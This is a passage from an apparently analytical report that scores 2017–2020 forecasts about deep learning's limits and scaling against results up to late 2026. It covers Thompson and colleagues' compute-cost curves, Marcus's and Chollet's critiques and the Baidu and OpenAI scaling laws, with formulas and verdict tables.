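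The problems with self-driving cars were better evidence, because they came from a real application with public records. Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a human taking over, according to reports filed in California. Tesla had not made its promised drive across the United States, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. These failures showed that good scores in image recognition were not enough to make a car drive safely. But they were weak evidence about deep learning as a whole, because a car has to make a very long series of decisions without a serious mistake, while people using a translation program can tolerate or correct its errors.

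Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen eventually, but it is impossible to predict when. That claim is too vague to score. But the title says the winter is "well on its way", and he ends the post by saying it is coming "perhaps sooner rather than later". Together these amount to "soon", which gives a deadline of May 2023. Neither funding nor interest had collapsed by then, or by December 2026.

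### The cost of a lower error rate

Neil Thompson, who also led the study of weather forecasts and Go programs described earlier, worked with much better data. Thompson and colleagues went through 1,058 papers to find out how error rates had fallen as compute grew. They also worked out the least that theory would lead one to expect:

1. Prediction error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Cutting the error by a factor of k therefore takes at least k² times as much data.
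2. Deep learning works well when a network has more parameters than training examples, so the network has to grow along with the data, also by k².
3. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, which gives k² × k² = k⁴.

By this reasoning, halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute. In practice it took far more. For ImageNet, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute:

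log10(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log10(C)

C is the amount of arithmetic a network does for one picture, relative to AlexNet. The error is the top-1 error, the share of pictures on which the network's first guess is wrong, so it is higher than the top-5 figures above. The formula gives an error of 31% at AlexNet's size and 14% at 1,000 times that size. Compute therefore grows with roughly the ninth power of the improvement (1/0.11 ≈ 9), so halving the error takes about 500 (2^9) times as much compute. The exponent of roughly 9 has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9.

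This fit used only 51 models, because few researchers reported their compute. It explained 43% of the variation in error. Arithmetic per picture also leaves out how many pictures a network trains on and how many times it trains on each one. Thompson and colleagues made a second estimate from the hardware, multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This second ImageNet fit used only 13 observations. Its slope was 0.07, which gives an exponent of about 14.

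The projections use this second exponent. The best ImageNet error in 2020 was 11.5%, and a system that accurate cost about $1 million to train. To reach 5%, compute would have to grow by a factor of

(11.5 / 5)^14 = 2.3^14 ≈ 116,000

or about 10^5, which raises the cost to around $100 billion. The table gives the corresponding projections for all five tests, converted from billions of operations to FLOP.

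| Test | Task | Best error in 2020 | First target | Compute for first target | Cost of first target | Cost of second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Name the object in a picture | 11.5% | 5% | 10^28 | $10^11 | $10^20 (for 1%) |
| MS COCO | Find and name every object | 46.7% | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | $10^36 (for 10%) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Highlight the answer to a question in a text | 4.6% | 2% | 10^24 | $10^7 | $10^10 (for 1%) |
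| CoNLL 2003 | Label names of people, places and organisations | 6.5% | 2% | 10^52 | $10^35 | $10^53 (for 1%) |
| WMT 2014 | Translate English into French | 54.4% | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | $10^35 (for 10%) |

Most of these sums are far larger than the world economy. They come from exponents of around 50 for object detection, named-entity recognition and translation, tasks on which researchers had used much more hardware for small gains. SQuAD's exponent was only 7.7, and reaching its first target would have cost about as much as training GPT-3 a few times.

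The exact figures deserve little trust. With 13 observations and a standard error of 0.02 on a slope of 0.07, the ImageNet exponent could be anywhere from about 9 to almost 40. The compute needed for a 5% error would then be between 2,000 and more than ten trillion times the 2020 level. The figures depend just as much on the shape of the curve. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version in which compute grows exponentially as the error falls, which matched the past about equally well but put the cost of a 5% error at $10^19, a hundred million times higher. For translation, the "error" is 100 minus the BLEU score, which compares the wording with particular reference translations. Even a good human translator may score well below 100, so a 10% error may be out of reach however much compute is used.

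The projections also leave out the improvement in methods over time, a trend reported in the paper. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their first ImageNet formula, they found that three years of better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that pace, methods alone would close a gap of 10^5 in 15 years. Spending $100 million instead of $1 million would reduce the gap to a factor of 1,000. Better methods, together with computing that gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, as it has recently, would close the rest in about six years. The team was cautious about this trend because better methods might help ordinary systems more than the best ones, and finding them might itself take more compute.

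### Results on the same tests by 2022

The July 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* can be used to test the 2020 curves. It lists newer records and fits new curves to a larger collection of papers. The last two columns of the table below show how much compute the old and new curves predict for the 2022 scores.

| Test | Best error, 2020 | Best error, July 2022 | Compute by the 2020 curve | Compute by the 2022 curve |
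|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | 3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| MS COCO | 46.7% | 36.7% | 10^28 | 3 × 10^22 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 10^26 | 10^23 |

None of the three had reached its first target by July 2022, but the scores had improved with much less compute than the 2020 curves implied. The difference is clearest for COCO. The old curve implied that reaching the 2022 error of 36.7% would take about 10^28 FLOP, 20 times what Grok 4 took three years later. Nobody can have used that much in 2022, so the old COCO curve was wrong. The projected cost of reaching the 30% target fell from $10^15 to about $1 million.

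For ImageNet, the gap is a factor of about 30. The original figures are rounded to the nearest power of ten, so the true gap could be several times smaller or larger. The estimated compute needed for a 5% error dropped from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP, and the estimated cost dropped from $100 billion to $1 billion. Better methods explain some of this, as does better data, since the new fit covered 104 observations instead of 13.

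SQuAD is harder to judge because the revision changed the measure. The 2020 projection used a score that gives partial credit when the highlighted words overlap with the right answer. The later one counts only exact matches, which rose from 89.9% to 90.6%. These figures don't settle whether anyone met the original target, but they show that little room for improvement was left, since people manage only 82.3% on the same measure. Some of the remaining "errors" are probably disagreements about which words to highlight.

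The ImageNet part of the 2020 result held up very well. The new exponents were between about 11 and 12, so halving the error still took roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as much compute. The fit was also much tighter, with compute explaining about 70% of the variation.

Thompson and colleagues gave a good reason not to think a curve for the whole field was too pessimistic, even though some families of networks seemed to scale far better. A family's curve can be steep simply because its small versions are bad, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the best version grows. NASNet, an image network that a search program had designed, had an exponent of only 5.3. Extending its curve to the compute of one of the largest vision models predicts an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the actual record, but no NASNet came close to that. EfficientNet, whose members were near the record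 at most sizes, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

### Progress on other tasks

According to the revised curve, reaching an ImageNet error of 5% takes about 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took five times as much in 2025, so by then at least one company could have paid for such a run. But xAI trained a language model instead, because a model that could write and program was worth far more to customers than slightly more accurate image labelling.

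The largest gains after 2020 came on tasks like these, which the five tests barely measured. GPT-3 appeared two months before Thompson and colleagues' paper, and its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples had no effect on any of the curves. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, a survey of more efficient training methods, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) list GPT-3 among recent advances with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They attribute all three mainly to larger models and more data.

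The choice of tests made such advances easy to miss. Thompson and colleagues wanted exact error rates, so they kept to tests with clear right and wrong answers, and the 2022 revision explicitly excludes models that generate language or audio. That rule is sensible for fitting a curve, but a new ability usually appears before anyone has a good test for it. A forecaster who uses only established tests will therefore tend to see progress flatten on a field's old problems and miss its progress on new ones.

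The new tests were neither easier nor less important than the ones on which progress had stalled, so switching to them was not just a way for supporters to make deep learning look healthy. GPT-3 had scored close to zero on the programming and mathematics tests that later models mastered. A flat curve can still matter, though. If a test closely matches the job that someone wants done, as miles between human interventions do for self-driving cars, slow progress on the test means slow progress towards doing that job.

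### The reply that the forecast was conditional

Thompson and colleagues presented their figures, including the $100 billion for an image classifier, as a measure of how much more efficient methods would have to become. They wrote that they did not expect researchers to reach the compute levels in their table, and that "along current trends" deep learning could not meet the targets. The falling estimates for ImageNet and COCO are therefore partly the improvement they had called for. Many researchers were working on the problem, and Bartoldson and colleagues classified more than 200 papers on more efficient training.

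Other people tended to drop the condition when they repeated the forecast. According to the summary of WIRED's *Prepare for Artificial Intelligence to Produce Less Wizardry*, the paper argues that progress on tasks such as translation and self-driving is likely to slow. Self-driving was not one of the five areas the team had studied.

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, defends the extrapolation as a way to show the size of the challenge. It grants that extrapolating so far would be unreasonable if the team believed that researchers would actually follow the curve to the end. The article's numbers can easily mislead, because it explains the growth in compute with a ninth-power relationship but bases its estimate of $100 billion for a 5% error rate on a fourteenth-power one. With the ninth power, compute would have to grow only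 1,800-fold, at a cost of about $2 billion.

Their reply works for the cost figures but less well for the broader forecast. Thompson and colleagues thought researchers would either find more efficient methods or abandon these problems, in which case "progress will languish". In the 2020 paper, they expected limits on compute to push the field towards methods that relied on it less. Efficiency did improve, but companies mostly used the gains to get more out of ever larger runs, and much of the effort went into different problems.

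### Verdicts

| Forecast | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, December 2017 | Vision and speech entered diminishing returns in 2016–2017. **Partly right** | None |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Image recognition has stopped gaining from extra compute. **Partly right** | An AI winter is coming, perhaps sooner rather than later. **Wrong** (hedged) |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Corporate interest in deep learning is winding down. **Wrong** | The same. **Wrong** (hedged) |
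| Thompson and colleagues, July 2020 (after the scaling laws) | Progress on five tests has depended on large increases in compute. **Right** | Along current trends, deep learning cannot reach the targets. **Too vague to score** |
| Thompson and colleagues, July 2020 (after the scaling laws) | The same. **Right** | Limits on compute will soon constrain many applications and push the field towards methods that need less of it. **Partly right** |

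The forecast about the targets is too vague to score because nobody defined what would count as leaving the current trend. It would stand whether or not a system reached a 5% error, since the team could credit any success to a new method. The second conclusion, which has a deadline of July 2025, earns partial credit because cost did encourage much work on efficiency, although the field still used far more compute.

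## Forecasts that deep learning lacked something essential

Some critics focused less on trends than on what a neural network can represent. They argued that some task requires an ability X, and that no network of the current kind can acquire X, however large the network or its dataset. If both claims are true, progress must stop at that task. A falling loss does not refute this argument, because the loss can keep falling on everything that doesn't need X.

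Sometimes the second premise is a theorem. For example, a network with two inputs and no hidden layer, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise, cannot learn to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. With both inputs at 0 the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. With one input at 1 the output must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum must then be greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. But with both inputs at 1 the output must be 0, so the sum can be no greater than t. No weights meet all these conditions.

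Adding one hidden layer solves the problem. A proof of this kind covers one design, so a forecast based on it fails if researchers change the design. People can then disagree about whether the new design is the same method, which is roughly what happened with deep learning.

### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus gave the best-known version of the argument in January 2018, writing that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". To show what he thought was missing, he used his own experiment from 1997, in which he had trained small networks to copy a number, so that f(x) = x. Each input unit stood for one binary digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. All the training examples were even. The networks learned to copy those numbers and some other even ones, but they failed on every odd number, giving, for example, f(15) = 14. Adding hidden units or layers did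 not help.

The failure follows from how training works. Back-propagation changes a weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it. Even numbers always have a 0 in the last binary place, so the weights leading from that input unit never change. The correct output in that place is also always 0, so training pushes the last output unit towards 0. When the network is then given 15, which is 1111 in binary, it outputs 1110, or 14.

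The rules "copy the number" and "copy the number, but always end with 0" fit the training examples equally well, but people choose the first without hesitation. Marcus had also found that seven-month-old infants could pick up abstract patterns from two minutes of made-up words. He concluded that networks could fill in gaps between examples they had seen but could not go beyond them, and he traced many of deep learning's other problems to this limitation.

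The experiment is weaker evidence about later systems than it seems. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have learned to copy the last one from its practice on the others. Marcus accepted that image networks do something similar when they recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, but he did not think the solution was general. The Transformer, which appeared seven months before his paper, also applies the same weights at every position in a text, but the paper's evidence about language came from older designs. Later models also trained on so much text that few everyday tasks were as unfamiliar to them as odd numbers were to the 1997 networks. This makes the problem of going beyond the training examples come up less often, though it does not solve it.

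### Ten concerns and their state in 2026

Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so they are descriptions of the technology in January 2018 and are not forecasts. These descriptions were fair. A program that had mastered the video game *Breakout* failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that language networks handled small differences between training and test data but failed "spectacularly" when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways.

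Marcus's concern about hierarchical structure has held up least well. In the sentence "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", a reader has to see that one clause sits inside another to know who set the record. Marcus thought networks that treated a sentence as a string of words had only poor substitutes for this structure. Linzen and Baroni (2021) explain that networks nevertheless learned grammar from large amounts of raw text, without the built-in preference for tree-shaped rules that many linguists had considered necessary. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) states that no purely symbolic system, meaning a program built from explicit rules, has matched language models' ability to write coherently and respond appropriately.

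Other concerns have lasted better. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger present a puzzle-solving program with no neural network and count its fully readable reasoning among its advantages. Change over time still causes errors. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months...*, a February 2025 essay claiming vindication, Marcus cited experiments by Colin Fraser in which AI systems had trouble identifying which teams athletes had played for over the years. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he still called language models unreliable and pointed to studies in which companies saw no return on their spending, though he mentioned an argument that things were improving.

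| Concern in 2018 | State in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data hunger | Still true of training, but a finished model can learn a task from a few examples | OpenAI employees partly blamed a shortage of good text for the disappointing Orion model in 2024 |
| Poor transfer between tasks | Much reduced | A general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 174 points on an index that combines many benchmarks |
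| Hierarchical structure | Overcome in practice | Language models write more fluently than any purely symbolic system, according to *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* |
| Open-ended inference | Largely overcome for single questions, but not for whole jobs | The best models score near the maximum on GPQA, but none of six met the standard of Epoch AI on its own work |
| Lack of transparency | Still true | Case and Danger offer readable reasoning as a reason to use more symbolic methods |
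| Little use of prior knowledge | Overcome by a different route, since models absorb knowledge from text | Scores on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, passed 90% by the end of 2024 |
| Confusing causation with correlation | Reduced, though the evidence is indirect | GLM 5.3 worked out from Firefox security fixes how an attacker could exploit the flaws |
| Need for a stable world | Partly true, since training stops at some date, although a model can look things up | The errors about athletes and their teams that Marcus cites |
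| Untrustworthy answers | Still true, probably to a lesser degree | The studies of poor returns that Marcus mentions |
| Difficult engineering | Still true of long tasks | Sinha and colleagues found that models which added numbers almost perfectly at first soon lost the running total |

### What Marcus forecast

Gary Marcus's most specific forecast concerned common sense. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected questions that people can answer without special training, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Marcus wrote that deep learning had "little to offer such problems". On whether a student should major in mathematics or neuroscience, he wrote, "No training set will tell us that." Web text turned out to be a training set that covers both questions indirectly, because people have written so much about food, clothes and university courses. Current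 chatbots answer such questions easily.

Marcus was also sceptical of a proposal from Yann LeCun and others to train networks on video by having them predict the next frame, which needs no human labels. He expected such systems to remain data-hungry and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". The biggest trial of the idea had networks predict words instead of video frames. If that trial counts, he was right about data and interpretability but wrong about open-ended inference.

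In a third forecast, Marcus warned that if driverless cars disappointed people after the early promises, the whole field could see a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. By his own account, they did disappoint. In March 2024 he wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that companies had spent over $100 billion on driverless cars with no commercial rollout. That was too harsh, since Waymo was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco. Investment in AI rose despite the disappointment he described.

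In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a Nautilus essay from the same period, however, Marcus denied that machines vastly more intelligent than people were "just around the corner". He was right if that phrase means within five years.

### Chollet and Hinton in 2017

Chollet made a stronger claim than Marcus, and one much easier to score. *The limitations of deep learning*, his May 2017 post on the blog of his software library Keras, described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations. Each layer bends and stretches the space of inputs a little, like one movement in uncrumpling a ball of paper. Training can find the right transformations only if the examples cover the space densely. He argued that most computer programs do not correspond to any smooth transformation that a network of practical size could learn.

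From this he inferred that programming, the scientific method and long-term planning were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". He predicted that a network trained on millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, would still be unable to read a new description and produce the code. By the end of 2024 the best models could turn most of HumanEval's short descriptions into working code, and by late 2026 they often completed a day's work or more.

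One weakness in the argument is that smoothness rules out less than it seems to. The function

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5)))

is smooth everywhere, yet it is below 0.0001 at x = 0.4 and above 0.9999 at x = 0.6, so it behaves almost exactly like a yes-or-no decision. The other weakness is that Chollet was thinking of a single pass from input to output. A language model that reasons in writing makes a new pass for every word and settles on a definite word after each one, which is closer to how a computer program runs.

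Chollet also distinguished "local generalization", which stays close to the training examples, from the "extreme generalization" of humans. He wrote that a network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. He assumed that the network would learn only from its own launches. Language models learn from what people have written, including physics textbooks, so much of what would be extreme generalization for a network trained on launches is local for them. That cannot fully explain their success, because no training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

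Chollet's remedy was to combine deep learning's pattern recognition with other methods, according to VentureBeat's *Understanding the limits of deep learning*. Other researchers had similar doubts. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, wrote that mainstream scientific intuition made it hard to accept that a method without explicit modelling or sophisticated reasoning could be enough for human-level intelligence. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not specify a task that a later system could pass or fail.

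Even Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped develop back-propagation and later AlexNet, had doubts. In September 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, and added, "My view is throw it all away and start again" (quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*). His statement is hard to score because accounts of his reasons differ. Marcus attributed his suspicion to the method's dependence on labelled data, while an article from WPI, a university in Massachusetts, presented it as doubt about whether back-propagation was close enough to how the brain works. If the problem was labelled data, language models solved it while still using back-propagation.

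Hinton did not hold this view for long. In November 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything" (quoted by Marcus). By May 2023 he had left Google and feared that the technology would become smarter than people (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*). His 2017 remark is therefore weak support for the view that deep learning was near its limits, although Marcus cited it for that purpose at the time.

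### Twenty-five experts and their list of limitations

In 2019 and early 2020, shortly before GPT-3, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford University interviewed 25 experts from machine learning, psychology, philosophy, neuroscience and other fields. Among other questions, Cremer asked what they believed deep learning would never be able to do. The interviews produced a list of 40 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone published a 34-entry version in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), worded as abilities that deep learning had yet to achieve on the way to human-level AI. Most of the experts' answers are therefore recorded as descriptions of deep learning at the time, like those of Marcus, and this report does not score them as forecasts. They can still show how quickly a list of missing abilities goes out of date.

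Choosing the most striking entries would bias the result, so the table takes every fifth one in the published order.

| Ability missing in 2020 | Definition, shortened | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical decomposition | Breaking tasks and objects into smaller parts | Largely achieved in software, where models often complete a day's work |
| Analogical reasoning | Detecting abstract similarities between fields | Unclear, since the definition does not suggest a particular test |
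| Mathematical reasoning | Finding proofs and following logical deductions | Achieved, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows |
| Theorising and hypothesising | Proposing theories and testing them against data | Partly achieved. In August 2026, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial part of the research, but mathematics needs no experiments |
| Active learning | Learning and exploring in self-directed ways | Partly achieved. Models find their own solutions by trial and error, but developers choose the problems |
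| Scalability | Learning new things without disproportionately more data or compute | Not achieved. By the 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11% |

Six entries are too few to give a percentage for the whole list. Models did best on the entry that named a recognisable task, mathematical proof. Much of the limitation remained in the entries that describe how a system learns, such as active learning or scalability, though models improved in other ways.

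Cremer and Whittlestone also tried to identify the abilities that would unlock others, so that progress on them could serve as an early warning. One tentative choice was flexible memory, which they expected to let a system keep learning as new data arrived. The other was symbol-like representation, meaning abstract and clearly separated concepts inside the network, which they expected to support grammar and mathematical reasoning. Models have since mastered grammar and made great progress in mathematics. Either something like symbols formed inside the networks or mathematics did not need them, and test scores alone are not enough to determine which. A forecaster waiting for clear signs of symbols would therefore have missed progress that was visible in mathematics scores.

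### Verdicts

| Forecast | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, May 2017 | Networks learn smooth transformations and need dense examples. **Partly right** | Programming, scientific method and long-term planning are out of reach however much data there is. **Wrong** |
| Hinton, September 2017 | None in his own words | Researchers should throw back-propagation away and start again. **Too vague to score** |
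| Marcus, January 2018 | Deep learning has no general way to go beyond its training examples. **Right** | It may well be approaching a wall. **Wrong** (hedged) |
| Marcus, January 2018 | No training set covers open-ended everyday problems. **Wrong** | Deep learning has little to offer on common sense. **Wrong** (hedged) |
| Marcus, January 2018 | Learning by prediction still lacks explicit variables. **Right** | It will not by itself solve the listed problems. **Partly right** |
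| Marcus, January 2018 | Driverless cars may disappoint. **Right** | If they do, AI could face a sharp downturn. **Wrong** (hedged) |
| Marcus, January 2018 | The same as for the wall. **Right** | Other techniques must supplement deep learning to reach general intelligence. **Too vague to score** |

Chollet's premise is partly right because a single pass through a network is smooth and training takes enormous numbers of examples, but neither fact limits a model as much as he thought. Marcus's forecast of a wall was wrong in the ordinary sense of the word, since abilities grew enormously over the following eight years. The forecast gets a score despite its "may well be" because Marcus used it to argue that the field should look elsewhere. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a December 2020 discussion of Marcus's paper, warned that success might have "intoxicated the research community",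 but it restates his argument and so does not count as separate evidence.

### Whether later systems are still deep learning alone

Marcus disagrees with this assessment of his record. In his March 2024 review, he went through about twenty statements from his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* and marked none of them wrong. Many were safe claims, such as that AI is full of hype or that current systems make stupid errors. He did say he would soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

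Marcus makes a better case in his essay of February 2025, arguing that adding data and compute to language models did not bring general intelligence, and that developers had to turn to new techniques, as he had said they would. He calls some of these techniques "neurosymbolic" because they combine neural networks with explicit rules. His main example is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose training used a "rule-based reward system" to check certain answers. He admits that he did not foresee how well OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

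Supporters of deep learning can reply that these systems' abilities still come from the network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights by the same back-propagation. The rules that check R1's answers during training are not part of the finished model. When a model runs a calculation in a separate program, the network determines when to do so and generates the instructions. Marcus's definition is also too broad. If rules outside the network make a system neurosymbolic, then so was some of the deep learning he was criticising. AlphaGo, for example, combined its networks with a search procedure and the fixed rules of Go, yet in 2018 he used Go as an example of the stable worlds in which deep learning works best.

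A third view, from Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), is that more compute and data do not fully explain the progress of AI, and that a new type of computation inside the networks was also crucial. That would support Marcus's belief that something was missing, but not his expectation that it would come from outside deep learning.

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between different claims.

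| Claim | What happened by late 2026 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models trained only to predict text will not reach general intelligence | Developers added other training before anyone had taken prediction alone much further | Marcus, provisionally |
| Further progress needs something other than networks trained by back-propagation | The new training methods still use back-propagation | His critics |
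| Networks need symbols built into them | Models learned language, programming and mathematics without them | His critics |
| The best systems will combine networks with symbolic tools | Models run code and use programs that check proofs | Marcus |
| Deep learning alone will not reach general intelligence | People agree on neither "alone" nor "general intelligence" | Nobody |

The first claim favours Marcus only provisionally, because companies also had commercial reasons to change course. The fourth is compatible with the optimists' view, because people use calculators and nobody concludes from this that human intelligence lacks something essential. Combining the two approaches is an old idea, which Lappin (2025) traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

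Better evidence would measure how much each part of a system contributes. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with the proof-checking program Lean used only at the end, or had worked back and forth with Lean. He also asked how often it had failed. He thought the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean in a field where a program can check the answers.

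The model's failure rate affects how much the system depends on the checker. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. Over 5,000 attempts, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. But it would produce only about five correct proofs among thousands of wrong ones, and without a checker someone would have to find them by hand. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of two, the checker adds little beyond confidence, though both systems could prove the same theorem. Even at one success in 1,000, the network does something remarkable, since random text would practically never contain a proof, but the system as a whole depends heavily on a symbolic tool.

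Developers could also train two copies of a model, only one of them on problems that a program can check, and compare the copies on work such as legal argument or planning an experiment. If the copy trained on those problems did much better at this work too, the training would have taught a general skill. If it improved only in mathematics and programming, Marcus's suspicion would look justified.

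Systems that combine neural and symbolic methods need a similar comparison. Case and Danger tested their symbolic program on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 13.33% on the public questions. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and they conclude that the two methods work better together than either alone. But combining two different programs often helps even when both are neural networks, as it did for the ImageNet winner of 2015. To show that the symbolic method caused the gain, the same network would have to improve less when combined with a second, equally good neural network than it did with the symbolic program.

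## Forecasts that more scale would keep working

Some optimists measured how error fell as data or compute grew, and expected the trend to continue. Others named jobs that deep learning would soon take over, such as reading X-rays or driving cars. The curves proved far more reliable than the forecasts about jobs, although the most influential curve was published with bad advice on how to allocate compute.

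### Curves for more data

At Baidu, a Chinese internet company, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training sets grow. They took leading networks from four fields and trained them on random portions of the data, each about twice the size of the one before, over a range of 100 to 1,000 times. For each portion they searched for the network size that did best. The work used about 50 years of GPU time. In every field the results fitted a power law:

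error = α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, and α and β are fitted numbers. The last column of the table follows from β.

| Task | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

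Theory had suggested an exponent of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that four times or twice the data, respectively, halves the error. Real tasks needed much more data than that. Better designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not make it fall faster as data grew, and two quite different kinds of language network had almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues expected larger datasets and networks to keep improving accuracy predictably until the remaining errors came from flaws in the data itself, such as wrong labels. On the largest portions of the data, the error drifted above the trend line. The team blamed imperfect tuning, and for the word models more tuning did bring the error back to the line or just above it.

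*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that such curves show that a power law exists but don't predict how a given network will perform, so it proposes a formula that depends on both the amount of data and the size of the network.

Google had run a similar test on pictures a few months before Baidu. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) noted that networks and chips had grown for five years while the standard training set had stayed at about a million pictures. The team trained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures from the web, with automatic labels that were wrong about 20% of the time, then adapted it to other tasks. Object detection scores rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tripling added roughly the same number of points.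 Training on the 300 million pictures instead of ImageNet raised the score on COCO from 34.3 to 36.7. Deeper networks gained more from the extra data. The team forecast that exponentially more data would still bring modest improvements. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that a second team found the same logarithmic pattern with pictures from Instagram.

The Google experiment also shows that a curve from one dataset may reveal little about another. Google used 300 million pictures, 250 times as many as ImageNet has. By the Baidu exponent, that increase should have cut the share of wrong first guesses on ImageNet from 22.5% to about 4%, but it fell only to 20.8%. The comparison is harsh, because the new pictures had noisy labels for different categories and the network stayed the same size. Still, anyone planning to collect more data would have faced the same problems.

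In 2019 the Baidu group used its curves to calculate what it would take to reach specific targets (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*). An ImageNet error of 5% would take 81 times as much data and a network 12 times as large. For next-word prediction, a loss of 2.48 per word, near the estimated limit for English, would take 77 billion words and 24 billion parameters. The group thought the image target "may not be far out of reach", since one pass through the data would take a single chip about three months, compared with 84 years for the word model.

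The word target was reached first. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's loss at about 1.73 per token, or about 2.4 per word at 1.4 tokens per word, the ratio in an earlier OpenAI dataset. The match is only rough because the texts differ, and GPT-3 used about seven times the projected parameters and three times the projected words. But GPT-3 appeared only eight months after the projection. The image target was much further off than the group thought. By its figures, one pass would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, so even a hundred passes would take less than 10^22 FLOP. Thompson and colleagues estimated that the 2022 record, an error of 9.0%, needed about 10^23 FLOP.

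### OpenAI's scaling laws

The best-known curves came from OpenAI in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted one formula for each input, assuming that the other inputs were not holding the model back:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)  L ∝ D^(−0.095)  L ∝ C^(−0.050)

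L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger models would keep performing better and would need fewer examples to reach a given loss. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised developers to spend most additional compute on size. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much training text.

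They noticed that this advice would eventually conflict with their own formulas. If data grows only as C^0.27, then under the data formula the loss can fall no faster than C^(−0.095 × 0.27), or about C^(−0.026). Under the compute formula, it falls as C^(−0.050). The two predictions cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the crossing could be ten times higher or lower. The researchers concluded that the formulas had to break down by that point, and conjectured that Transformers might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 later took about 243,000 petaflop/s-days, well past the upper end of that range, and was far more capable than GPT-3.

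### GPT-3 as a test of the curves

Brown and colleagues tested the forecast within months by training eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

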